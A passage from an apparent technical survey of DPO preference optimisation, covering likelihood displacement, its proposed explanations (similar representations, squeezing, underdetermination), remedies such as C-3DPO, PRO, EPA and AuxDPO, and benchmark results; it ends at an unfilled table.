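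Other groups reported the same decline, and some blamed limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called the decline likelihood displacement and removed those complications one by one. They used prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The table shows averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

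| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's probability, before and after its largest fall | Some tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and Yes with a leading space |

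In the last row, the model still agrees with the statement and only the formatting has changed, a shift Razin and colleagues call benign. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and also with IPO, the variant with a finite target margin. So training on a single pair of one-token responses to one prompt is enough to cause displacement.

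In Kim and colleagues' test on a single pair, by contrast, the winner became more likely, as one would hope. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues' comes from a single step, while the other comes from a whole training run on deliberately chosen tokens. When they took one step on a large batch of pairs, many winners did become less likely.

In the more worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two models with DPO solely to make them refuse unsafe requests more often. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs.

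Both models refused less often after training. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so most of the training consisted of preferring one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the particular reward model did not cause the drop. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs in which both responses complied, also lowered the refusal rate.

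### Where the probability goes in longer responses

With single-token answers one can list every alternative. With responses of several hundred tokens one can't, so researchers have used indirect measures.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tracked the log of the total probability of the labelled pair, log(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-judged responses. Under DPO, both responses became less likely, the rejected one more sharply. The total fell steadily, so some of the probability must have moved to responses outside the pair.

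That measurement doesn't show which responses gained probability. Two responses of several hundred tokens hold a minute share of the total probability even before training, and that share could have gone to good paraphrases as easily as to nonsense. Cho and colleagues argue that responses similar to the pair probably became less likely too, but they infer this from how language models work. The training also repeated this small dataset a hundred times, far more than a normal run would.

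They attribute the loser's larger fall to the steepness of the logarithm near zero. If the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.1, raising the winner to 1 would add only 0.92 to the log of the winner-to-loser ratio, while cutting the loser to 0.001 would add 4.6. This explanation is persuasive for short answers, but a long winning response might have a log-probability of −200, which leaves it plenty of room to rise as well.

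Mouiche and Bahi measured more of the distribution. They trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and compared log-probabilities before and after DPO:

| Responses | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Preferred | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |
| The model's most probable output | +5.85 |

The margin grew by 14.45, so the training went well by DPO's standard. But the likelihood of the unrelated responses, which appeared in none of the comparisons, fell even further than that of the rejected ones, and the model's most likely output became more likely.

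The effect varied among larger models. On Anthropic-HH, the preferred responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback LLaMA-7B's preferred responses rose by 1.13. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that size alone doesn't determine the effect. Part of the difference on Anthropic-HH is how far each model moved, since LLaMA's margin grew by only 0.82. But LLaMA's preferred responses also fell by less for each unit of margin gained, 0.07 compared with 0.82 for Pythia and 1.48 for Qwen, so something about the model or its starting point must matter too.

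### Three explanations

For the winner itself, the formula for one step gives a change proportional to ‖g(y_w)‖² − g(y_w) · g(y_l). The winner's probability therefore falls if the dot product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the winner's gradient. Razin and colleagues trace this overlap between gradients to similar representations inside the network. A language model summarises the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the dot product of that embedding with the token's own vector.

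Suppose these vectors have just one dimension, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. To favour No over Never, training moves the hidden embedding in the positive direction, because No is the more positive of the two. But this favours Yes even more, because Yes is the most positive of the three. If No, Never and Yes start with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, then once the log of the ratio of No's probability to Never's has risen by 2, No has fallen to 24% and Yes has risen to 76%.

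For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each response, giving vectors H_w and H_l, and define a similarity score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

They tested it by training on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. In every model, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in subsets with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suspected, did not predict the falls. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. These results are the best evidence for any of the three explanations, because the score is computed from the model before training and correctly predicts the effects of training.

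*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a **squeezing effect** that occurs when training pushes a token down. The token's own logit falls, and each other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most probable of them gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and one large step, with a learning rate of 2, pushes down the last. The probabilities become 98.2%, 1.2%, 0.6% and 0.02%. The two middle tokens lose most of their probability, although the update targeted only the last token.

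Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the most probable alternative always gains probability. They also find that squeezing is worse when the rejected token was already unlikely, as it often is when another model or a person wrote the responses. During DPO, none of the responses they tracked became more likely, including ones similar to the winner. Probability shifted to the outputs that were already most probable, which may explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

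Later papers give more specific explanations of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability, because the weight σ(−m) often does not reduce their gradients enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces it to errors that grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

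Guo and colleagues argue that research on training dynamics overlooks the loss itself, which stays the same if the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fall by the same amount. This explains why nothing stops the decline, but not why it happens, since the loss would also stay the same if both rose by the same amount.

The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

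| Explanation | When the winner should fall most | What should gain |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | The two responses have similar hidden embeddings | Responses that lie in the direction from loser to winner |
| Squeezing | The loser is already improbable and one output dominates | The most probable output |
| Underdetermination | No prediction | No prediction |

### Evidence that could separate them

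The single-token experiments count against squeezing as a complete explanation. When the winner and loser are single tokens after the same prompt, the two updates cancel exactly on every other logit, so the winner's logit rises, the loser's falls and the rest stay the same. If each logit could change independently, the winner would always become more likely. But in Razin and colleagues' runs its probability fell by at least 0.21, so the shared vectors must be responsible.

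In longer responses, squeezing can act on the part of the loser after the two texts diverge, where there is no opposing push from the winner. But it can lower the winner's probability only if the change spreads to the winner's text, which again requires shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that accounting for both pushes and the sequence of tokens makes the effect more complicated.

The refusal experiment is also hard to explain by squeezing. Each model had generated its own pairs, so the rejected responses were not made of tokens to which it assigned low probability, but the loss of refusals was still severe.

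Mouiche and Bahi's remedy seems at first to provide direct evidence for squeezing. They multiply the loser's log-ratio by a gate, σ(50(s − 0.1)), where s is the geometric mean of the loser's token probabilities. The gate is almost 1 when s is 0.3 and about 0.02 when s is 0.02, so it mostly removes the downward push on losers that are already improbable. With this gate, the preferred responses on Pythia-410M rose by 1.17 instead of falling by 11.90, and unrelated responses fell by only 1.42.

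But the gate would help under either account, because it also shrinks the overlap term g(y_w) · g(y_l) in the winner's update and keeps the margin smaller, so the winner's own signal lasts longer. Ren and Sutherland had proposed extra supervised fine-tuning before DPO as a remedy for squeezing, but it made little difference in the same experiment, where preferred responses still fell by 12.20.

The margin in that run grew by 8.86, almost the same as the 8.48 that IPO reached, but the preferred responses fell about thirteen times as much as the 0.95 they fell under IPO. Neither loss determines the absolute level, so something else must account for the difference.

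A cleaner experiment would independently vary the two suspected causes, the CHES score and the loser's probability. One could choose some pairs with the same score but different loser probabilities, and others with equally probable losers but different scores, then train on each group until the margins matched. If the loser's probability still affected the decline at a fixed score, that would be evidence for squeezing. Adding a term that fixes the absolute level, as PRO does, would then show how much of the decline depends on the loss leaving that level undetermined.

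### When a falling likelihood does no harm

Sometimes a preferred response should become less likely. In the example, B beats A two times in three, but C is better than both. At β = 0.5, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.102, 0.245 and 0.653. B's probability falls from 0.3 because some of it moves to C.

Some decline is also mathematically unavoidable. The earlier formula for the average implicit reward implies that the log-probability of responses written by the reference falls on average whenever the policy changes. If the reference wrote both responses in every pair, winners can therefore rise on average only if losers fall by more. If the developer has first fine-tuned the reference on the winners until it writes responses just like them, the average log-probability of new winners must fall. This doesn't fully explain displacement,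 since Razin and colleagues also saw it in models that had skipped that fine-tuning, but it means that a modest fall isn't a sign of failure.

Results on ordinary tasks support the same conclusion. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless on such tasks. In Cho and colleagues' main experiments, DPO raised the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 23.0 to 25.3. Adding Pal and colleagues' penalty for lowering the probability of preferred responses raised the score further, to 26.5. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, DPO scored 72.5 with the penalty and 72.7 without it. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the small differences may be noise.

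GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, acting as judges, preferred the gated models' responses to those of the ungated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, though on only 30 prompts. Refusals are a harder case because the responses that gain probability can be the ones the training was meant to prevent. A developer can detect this by reading responses sampled from the trained model, but not from the log-probabilities of the training pairs, because those fall in both harmless and harmful cases.

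## What added terms or data settle the missing probabilities?

Comparisons of A and B don't determine C's probability, but a developer can settle it by adding a term to the loss or by adding data. An extra term selects one of the policies that fit the existing comparisons equally well, using an assumption about C that may be wrong. New comparisons provide evidence about C only if they include C.

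### Raising the likelihood of preferred responses

The simplest addition is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the winners:

L_DPO(θ) − λ × average over triples of log π_θ(y_w|x)

The new term depends on the winner's absolute probability, so the loss now rises if the winner and loser become less likely by the same factor. In the example, A and B both win some of their comparisons, so giving C any probability leaves less for the recorded winners. The loss keeps falling as C's probability approaches zero, and with a very small λ the policy approaches (0.455, 0.545, 0). The term therefore settles C's probability at zero, which is the worst possible value because C is the best response. Adding the term amounts to assuming that the recorded winners are the only responses worth giving.

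Guo and colleagues warn that added supervised terms may work against the purpose of preference training, as the example shows. B wins twice as often as A, so the likelihood term pushes the ratio of B to A towards 2, whereas DPO's ratio is 1.2 because it also depends on the reference. As λ grows, the best policy moves towards (1/3, 2/3, 0).

Pal and colleagues' penalty is milder, since it only discourages a fall below the reference value and leaves any level above it open.

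### Constraining the probabilities of the pair

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the reference gives the winner a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01, β is 1, and the training label is softened so that the winner's target odds are 10 to 1. Minimising the loss then requires

π(y_w|x) = η π(y_l|x), with η = 10 × 0.02/0.01 = 20

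The probabilities 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this equation, although the loser has become more likely. So do 0.001 and 0.00005, although the winner has become less likely. (The paper prints the last number as 0.0002, which would give a ratio of 5.)

C-3DPO adds a second equation. For an increasing function φ, it requires φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) to keep the value it had under the reference. Both probabilities then can't move in the same direction, and Asadi and colleagues prove that the winner's must rise and the loser's must fall. They consider two choices of φ:

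- With φ(u) = log u, the product of the two probabilities stays at 0.0002. The solution is 0.063 for the winner and 0.0032 for the loser, which leaves 0.934 for all other responses.
- With φ(u) = u, their sum stays at 0.03. The solution is 0.0286 and 0.0014, which leaves 0.97 for the others, as before training.

Either equation determines the pair's two probabilities and therefore the total probability of all other responses. But that total can be split among them in any way, so a single string of gibberish could receive all of it.

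The logarithmic version makes the two implicit rewards sum to zero, which nothing in the preference data supports. When labellers compare only A and B in the running example, this version gives the policy (0.354, 0.424, 0.222), which implies that C beats B 44% of the time instead of 67%. The constraint can also conflict with the comparisons. If labellers compare all three pairs, the implicit rewards must sum to zero within each pair, and only the untrained reference satisfies this. For short answers the constraint may even be impossible to satisfy. With β = 0.1 and only A and B compared, B would need a probability of 9.6.

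In practice, C-3DPO uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint. The logarithmic version adds

λ [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]²

with λ = 0.0002 in the experiments. For the earlier pair that starts at log-probabilities of −100, the penalty is 0.14 if training ends at −90 and −136 and 4.3 if it ends at −150 and −196, whereas the DPO loss is about 0.01 in both cases. The penalty therefore discourages the shared decline even with a small λ, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner rises.

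Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its responses with those of a DPO model on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic versions did better against DPO than the versions that preserve the sum, possibly because preserving the sum hardly allows the winner's probability to rise. If the two responses start equally likely, the winner's probability can at most double, which raises a log-probability of −100 by only 0.7. The logarithmic versions also scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that GPT-4 grades, and one of them beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model.

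A related method, Cal-DPO, sets the target for the implicit reward at ½ for the winner and −½ for the loser. The aim was to match the scale of the true rewards, but as Asadi and colleagues point out, nobody knows those rewards, so the method uses these constants instead.

### Treating unseen responses as ties

Guo and colleagues instead look for the missing information inside the DPO loss. Consider a pair in which y wins with probability p, and let t be the gap between the two implicit rewards. The pair's loss can be rewritten as

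−p log σ(t) − (1 − p) log σ(−t) = −(p − ½)t + KL(½ ‖ σ(t)) + log 2

The KL term is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(t). It is smallest when t is zero. Now draw both responses independently from a distribution μ, and let q(y) be the average probability that y beats its opponent, minus ½. Averaging over pairs gives their Theorem 3.1, in which the population DPO loss has the same gradient as

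−β E[q(y) log π(y)] + ½ E[KL(½ ‖ σ(s(y) − s(y′)))]

where s is the implicit reward. Guo and colleagues call the first term the optimiser and the second the regulariser. The optimiser raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time. In the example, if μ gives each response a third and a response ties with itself, q is −0.156 for A, 0 for B and 0.156 for C. The regulariser holds the policy near the reference.

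Only the optimiser contains labellers' choices. A developer can therefore compute the regulariser for responses that nobody compared, but ordinary DPO computes both terms from the labelled pairs alone. Guo and colleagues study the loss that keeps the whole regulariser, with a weight α on it. If μ gives every response some probability and a best policy exists, their Corollary 3.3 states that for some constant C₀:

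- π(y)/π_ref(y) = C₀ if nobody compared y, or if q(y) is zero in the data;
- π(y)/π_ref(y) > C₀ if y was compared and q(y) is positive;
- π(y)/π_ref(y) < C₀ if y was compared and q(y) is negative.

This settles every probability. Two responses that don't appear in the preference data keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so a fluent answer stays far more likely than gibberish.

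The regulariser can't be computed in full because there are too many possible responses. Guo and colleagues' practical method, PRO (proximalised preference optimisation), groups all unseen responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so calculating it requires no extra sampling. For pairwise data and a particular α, PRO amounts to ordinary DPO with invented labels that count every comparison between a labelled response and the hyper response as an even split.

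Suppose labellers compare A and B, C is the hyper response, and μ gives C half the weight. The best policy is then (0.433, 0.363, 0.205). As C's weight in μ shrinks, the best policy approaches (0.362, 0.434, 0.205), the same result that gradient descent reached earlier when each response had its own logit. With PRO, the loss itself determines this result, which earlier depended on how the model was trained. C's probability is still half of what it should be, because the labellers would not have called C a tie.

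With more than one unseen response, the hyper response fixes only their total probability, at C₀ times their total under the reference model (Theorem 4.1). The probabilities of individual unseen responses are again undetermined. Guo and colleagues consider this much less serious than DPO's problem, because the fixed total limits how far any one response's probability can rise and most unseen responses start out extremely unlikely.

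The limit is weak for long responses, however. If the winner and loser each have a log-probability of −200, the unseen responses hold practically all the probability both before and after training, so the probability of one of them could still rise to nearly 1. PRO does control the labelled pair in this case. The hyper response's implicit reward is almost exactly zero, so the invented ties pull the winner's and loser's implicit rewards towards zero. With a single hard label and half of μ's weight on the hyper response, these rewards settle at 0.53 and −0.53. This solution is finite, unlike DPO's, and similar to what C-3DPO and Cal-DPO are designed to produce.

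Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results across several values of β. PRO scored 29.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with 19.2 for DPO. It also scored higher on MT-Bench (6.06 to 5.52) but slightly lower on ARC's science questions (61.3 to 61.8). When they trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, DPO's responses became much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady.

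They interpret growing length as a sign of underdetermination, but in the same experiment KTO's average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate fell by 6.64 points, even though KTO evaluates responses one at a time and should not have this problem. Their interpretation is therefore doubtful, since longer responses can evidently have other causes.

### Choosing the best of all responses

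Hong and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model itself. Their energy-based model describes the probability that labellers prefer y to every other possible response:

p(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x, y′))

For the example, this gives probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The fitted model has the same form, with the implicit reward in place of r. Maximum likelihood makes the fitted distribution equal to the true one, so the implicit rewards match the true rewards up to a constant. The only best fit is therefore the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective, (0.263, 0.316, 0.421).

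The policy is unique because of the kind of data the theorem assumes. A labeller who picks C from all three responses reveals something about each. With comparisons of every pair, Bradley–Terry would identify the same policy. Hong and colleagues also assume that only finitely many responses could be anyone's favourite and that all others have a reward of minus infinity. A network that gives every response a positive probability can approach the resulting policy but not reach it exactly.

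Nobody can ask a labeller to choose among all possible strings, and nobody can compute the sum in the denominator. Their practical loss, energy preference alignment (EPA), replaces it with a short sum. As Hong and colleagues define it, the loss on a triple is

−log [exp s(y_w) / (exp s(y_w) + exp s(y_l) + Σ_j exp s(y_j))]

The responses y_j are *weak negatives*, which EPA takes from the responses to other prompts in the same training batch. A recipe might serve as a weak negative for a question about tax law. Weak negatives require no extra data collection, and hardly anyone would prefer them to an answer written for the prompt. Without them, the loss is the same as DPO's.

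Weak negatives connect the labelled pair to some of the responses that nobody compared. We can safely assume they are worse than the winner, but they provide information only about obviously wrong responses. An excellent answer that no model wrote for the dataset remains unconnected. EPA also treats the recorded winner as if it always won, so the loss on a finite dataset keeps falling as the winner's lead grows and never reaches a minimum. The guarantee of a unique best fit applies to the ideal likelihood. Hong and colleagues prove that a loss of this form approaches the ideal one as the numbers of examples and negatives grow, if the negatives come from a particular kind of random perturbation of the winners. They chose EPA's negatives by a rule of thumb based on that result. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they claim that the error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives, but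 they omit this claim from the abstract of the version published in 2025.

The idea for weak negatives came from a test of DPO. If DPO had recovered the true rewards, mismatched responses should have had much lower implicit rewards than rejected responses, which at least address the prompt. After training, their implicit rewards were not substantially lower, as one would expect if no comparison had determined those rewards. Mouiche and Bahi's measurements with Pythia-410M look similar, with unrelated responses losing about as much log-probability as rejected ones.

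The error matters more for scoring responses than for generating them. If the reference model gives a recipe a log-probability of −400 as an answer to the tax question, the policy will almost never produce the recipe, even if the recipe's implicit reward is much too high. But someone who used the implicit reward to rank existing texts could rate the recipe about as highly as a mediocre answer.

The table applies the different terms to the example, where labellers compare only A and B and β is 1.

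| Method | A | B | C | What determines C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the highest expected reward minus KL penalty | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | The labellers' true reward for C |
| DPO with a small likelihood term | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0 | Only recorded winners are worth giving |
| C-3DPO, logarithmic | 0.354 | 0.424 | 0.222 | A's and B's implicit rewards add up to zero |
| C-3DPO, sum | 0.364 | 0.436 | 0.200 | A and B keep their total probability |
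| PRO, half the weight on C | 0.433 | 0.363 | 0.205 | C ties with A and B |
| EPA, with C as a weak negative | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0 | C loses to every winner |

Each method assigns C a definite probability, and all of these probabilities are too low. A probability of zero would have been correct if C had been gibberish.

### Sampling new responses from the policy

The alternative is to find out what labellers think of C. In on-policy training, the current policy writes new responses and a labeller compares them. This helps because the policy most often writes the responses to which it gives the most probability. Suppose DPO has led to the policy (0.05, 0.06, 0.89), which gives C too much probability. About 20% of independently sampled pairs will consist of C and one of the other two responses, so labellers will soon have compared C often enough for training to bring its probability down.

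Fresh samples correct responses that have become too likely much faster than they discover good ones that the policy rarely writes. With the policy (0.45, 0.54, 0.01), only 2% of pairs contain C and another response, although C is the best of the three. A long response with a log-probability of −200 would practically never be sampled. Some methods therefore choose the samples deliberately. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) mentions an online version of DPO with added exploration, and PILAF, which changes how responses are generated so that the gradient of the preference loss points in the same direction as that of the true objective.

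Old data also become less useful as the policy changes. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Tang and others that if all the compared responses come from the reference policy, any pairwise loss stops tracking the KL-regularised objective once the trained policy has moved far enough from the reference.

The main drawback is that generating text is slow. Guo and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on the same text. New responses also need new labels, which a developer could get from a preference model like those in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). These models take two responses together and output the probability that the first one wins. With unlimited data, the best such model gives the true preference probabilities even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But it too learns from a finite set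 of comparisons, so its estimate for an unfamiliar response is an extrapolation.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Human labels usually cost more than generated text. Han and colleagues therefore propose generating many responses to each prompt and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. They ask how far the policy trained on n labels will fall short of the best possible value of the KL-regularised objective. For large n, they prove upper and lower bounds that are both proportional to

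tr(I Σ⁺)/n

The matrix I measures how much a small change in each direction of the parameters would change the optimal policy. Σ measures how strongly the chosen pairs respond to the same change, and Σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ. The trace is large if labellers rarely compare the pairs that would give information about a direction that strongly affects that policy.

When each response has its own logit and β is 1, the trace can be computed by treating each compared pair as a wire whose conductance equals its share of the labels. If R(y, y′) is the resistance between two responses, the trace is the sum of π*(y)π*(y′)R(y, y′) over all pairs. In the example, equal shares for the three pairs make every R equal to 2 and the trace equal to 0.65. With the earlier split of 999 labels comparing A and B for every one comparing B and C, the trace is 244. The bound then requires about 370 times as many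 labels for the same accuracy.

If no wire connected C to the others, its resistance to them would be infinite. Han and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the chosen pairs cover every direction that matters, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the population loss has only one minimiser. Their result therefore shows how to learn identifiable quantities efficiently, not how to make other quantities identifiable. The best choice of pairs also depends on the optimal policy, which isn't known in advance, so they use the reference policy instead and prove that little is lost if the two are close.

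In simulations with known rewards, this design produced policies closer to the optimal one than choosing pairs uniformly did. In a simulation with 16 candidate responses for each of 200 prompts, its shortfall from the optimal policy was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier method for choosing pairs, and 58–61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Choosing responses in proportion to their reference probability did poorly and improved little with more labels, because most comparisons were among a few responses that were already likely.

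They then trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on a selected half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic-HH, and again on a selected 60%. Both times, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's responses more often than those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. Both models used the same loss, so the difference came from the data. But every candidate pair was already in the dataset, so the experiment tests whether the method selects better from known responses, not whether it finds missing ones.

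### Was identifiability the cause?

Several of these methods beat DPO on benchmarks, but experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that the reason is more complicated than settling the missing probabilities. They compared EPA with other changes to DPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

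| Method | Involves responses outside the pair? | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 17.43% | 7.55 |
| EPA, 2 weak negatives | Yes | 19.20% | 7.71 |
| EPA, 6 weak negatives | Yes | 16.63% | 7.57 |
| DPO with a constant margin | No | 22.33% | 7.67 |
| DPO weighted towards likely responses (WPO) | No | 21.90% | 7.56 |
| Likelihood term, no reference (CPO) | No | 13.63% | 7.11 |
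| EPA with a constant margin | Yes | 23.00% | 7.68 |

EPA with two weak negatives beats DPO on both tests. But adding a constant to the loser's implicit reward in DPO raises the AlpacaEval score by 4.9 points, compared with 1.8 for EPA, without bringing in any new responses. WPO also uses only the existing pairs, giving more weight to responses the current policy is likely to generate, and gains 4.5 points. Large improvements are therefore possible without further constraining the missing probabilities.

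More weak negatives should bring EPA closer to the ideal likelihood, but EPA with six weak negatives did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. When Hong and colleagues used three rejected responses per prompt, increasing the weak negatives from two to eight raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.03% to 24.54% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.58 to 7.19. The effect of extra negatives therefore depends on the test and the other data. CPO's poor result is weak evidence against likelihood terms, because CPO also drops the reference model.

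PRO's results are similarly ambiguous. Guo and colleagues created a dataset with only 1% of the desired responses, and PRO won 5.57% of comparisons with the β that had worked best on the full data. Increasing the regulariser's weight α to 17.5 raised this to 57.21%, above the 53.37% PRO had achieved with all the data. A best policy may not exist when α is too small, so the larger α could have restored one. It could equally have helped just by keeping the policy closer to the reference.

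Asadi and colleagues found that raising the winner's probability did not always produce the best model, and that the best results usually came from models that had made some unseen responses more likely. This complicates their own account, because a method can keep the labelled pair's probabilities from collapsing without improving what the model writes, which is nearly always an unseen response.

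A direct test would withhold some good and some bad responses from training, have labellers compare them afterwards, and check whether the trained policy's implicit rewards predict those comparisons better with a given remedy than without it. Hong and colleagues' test with mismatched responses does part of this, but only for responses that are certain to lose.

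## What does training return when no available policy explains the preferences?

Most of the argument so far depends on the assumptions that the policy can be any distribution over responses and that labellers follow Bradley–Terry. If both hold, some policy predicts every preference probability correctly. If the network is too limited, or if people choose in some other way, there may be no such policy. Training still returns a policy, but which one depends on how often labellers compared each pair of responses.

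### A projection weighted by the comparisons

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes the outcome as a projection. For a pair of responses y and y′, let p be the probability that labellers prefer y, let p_θ = σ(s(y) − s(y′)) be the probability implied by the policy's implicit rewards s, and let n be the number of times labellers compared the pair. The population loss equals a constant plus

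Σ n d(p ‖ p_θ), with d(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The constant measures how unpredictable the labellers are, which no policy can change. The function d is the KL divergence between the distributions of two biased coins with probabilities p and q of heads, and it is zero only when p = q. DPO therefore picks the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the network can express, with each pair weighted in proportion to n.

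If the network can express the true reward, every divergence is zero at the best policy, so it doesn't matter how often each pair was compared. Otherwise, lowering the error on one pair raises it on another, and how often each pair was compared determines which one the policy gets wrong. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response combinations, so it can't express every possible reward.

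The paper illustrates this with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1), and the reference policy has θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of one third. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0). Responses 1 and 2 both have higher rewards than response 3, but no θ gives both a higher implicit reward than response 3.

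Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Labellers prefer response 1 with probability σ(2 − 1) = 73%, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. With β = 10, θ is about 0.1 and the policy is (0.367, 0.301, 0.332). This policy implies that labellers prefer response 2 to response 3 only 27% of the time, when they actually prefer it 88% of the time. The error adds little to the loss because so few comparisons involve response 2. Training has made the best response, response 2, less likely and the second-best, response 1, more likely, and the mean reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97.

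The table shows how the result changes with the choice of pairs, again for β = 10.

| Which pairs labellers compare | θ | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Almost only 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Almost only 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.04 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| No training | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

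The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective has θ ≈ −0.05 and a mean reward of about 2.02. DPO finds this policy when labellers mostly compare responses 1 and 2. When they mostly compare responses 2 and 3, DPO moves θ in the right direction but too far, and the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

Every row assumes unlimited data, labellers who follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and an optimiser that finds the minimum, so the reversal doesn't come from a failure of any of these. Poor coverage doesn't cause it either, since the reference policy gives each response a third of the probability. The reversal is also worse than likelihood displacement, because the margin between the two best responses has the wrong sign.

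### AuxDPO

Many different rewards have the same best θ when the policy is this limited. A small change in θ moves probability between responses 1 and 2 and leaves response 3 almost unchanged, so the best θ depends only on the gap between the first two rewards. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. Such changes form the null space mentioned earlier, and rewards that differ only by them form a class. The class containing (2, 3, 1) also contains the implicit reward (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent with βθ = −0.5.

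AuxDPO uses this fact to fit the preferences without distorting the policy. It gives each response a trainable offset δ(y) and replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

s(y_w) + δ(y_w) − s(y_l) − δ(y_l)

The offsets must satisfy Σ_y π_ref(y|x) δ(y) g(y) = 0, summed over prompts as well, where g(y) is the gradient of log π(y|x) at the reference. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must therefore have the same offset relative to response 3. With βθ = −0.5 and offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, all three predicted preferences are correct, so the counts no longer affect the answer. The policy doesn't use the offsets when it generates text.

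The guarantee holds only for large β, because it assumes the policy responds linearly to small changes in its parameters. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 and a mean reward of 2.20, while the best θ is about −1, with a mean reward of 2.42. AuxDPO still does much better than DPO, which would give θ = 1 and a mean reward of 1.85 if nearly all comparisons were between responses 1 and 3.

The paper tests AuxDPO on language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The next table gives that model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The preference data came from UltraFeedback in one setting and from MMLU-Pro itself in the other, with a correct answer as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser.

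| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
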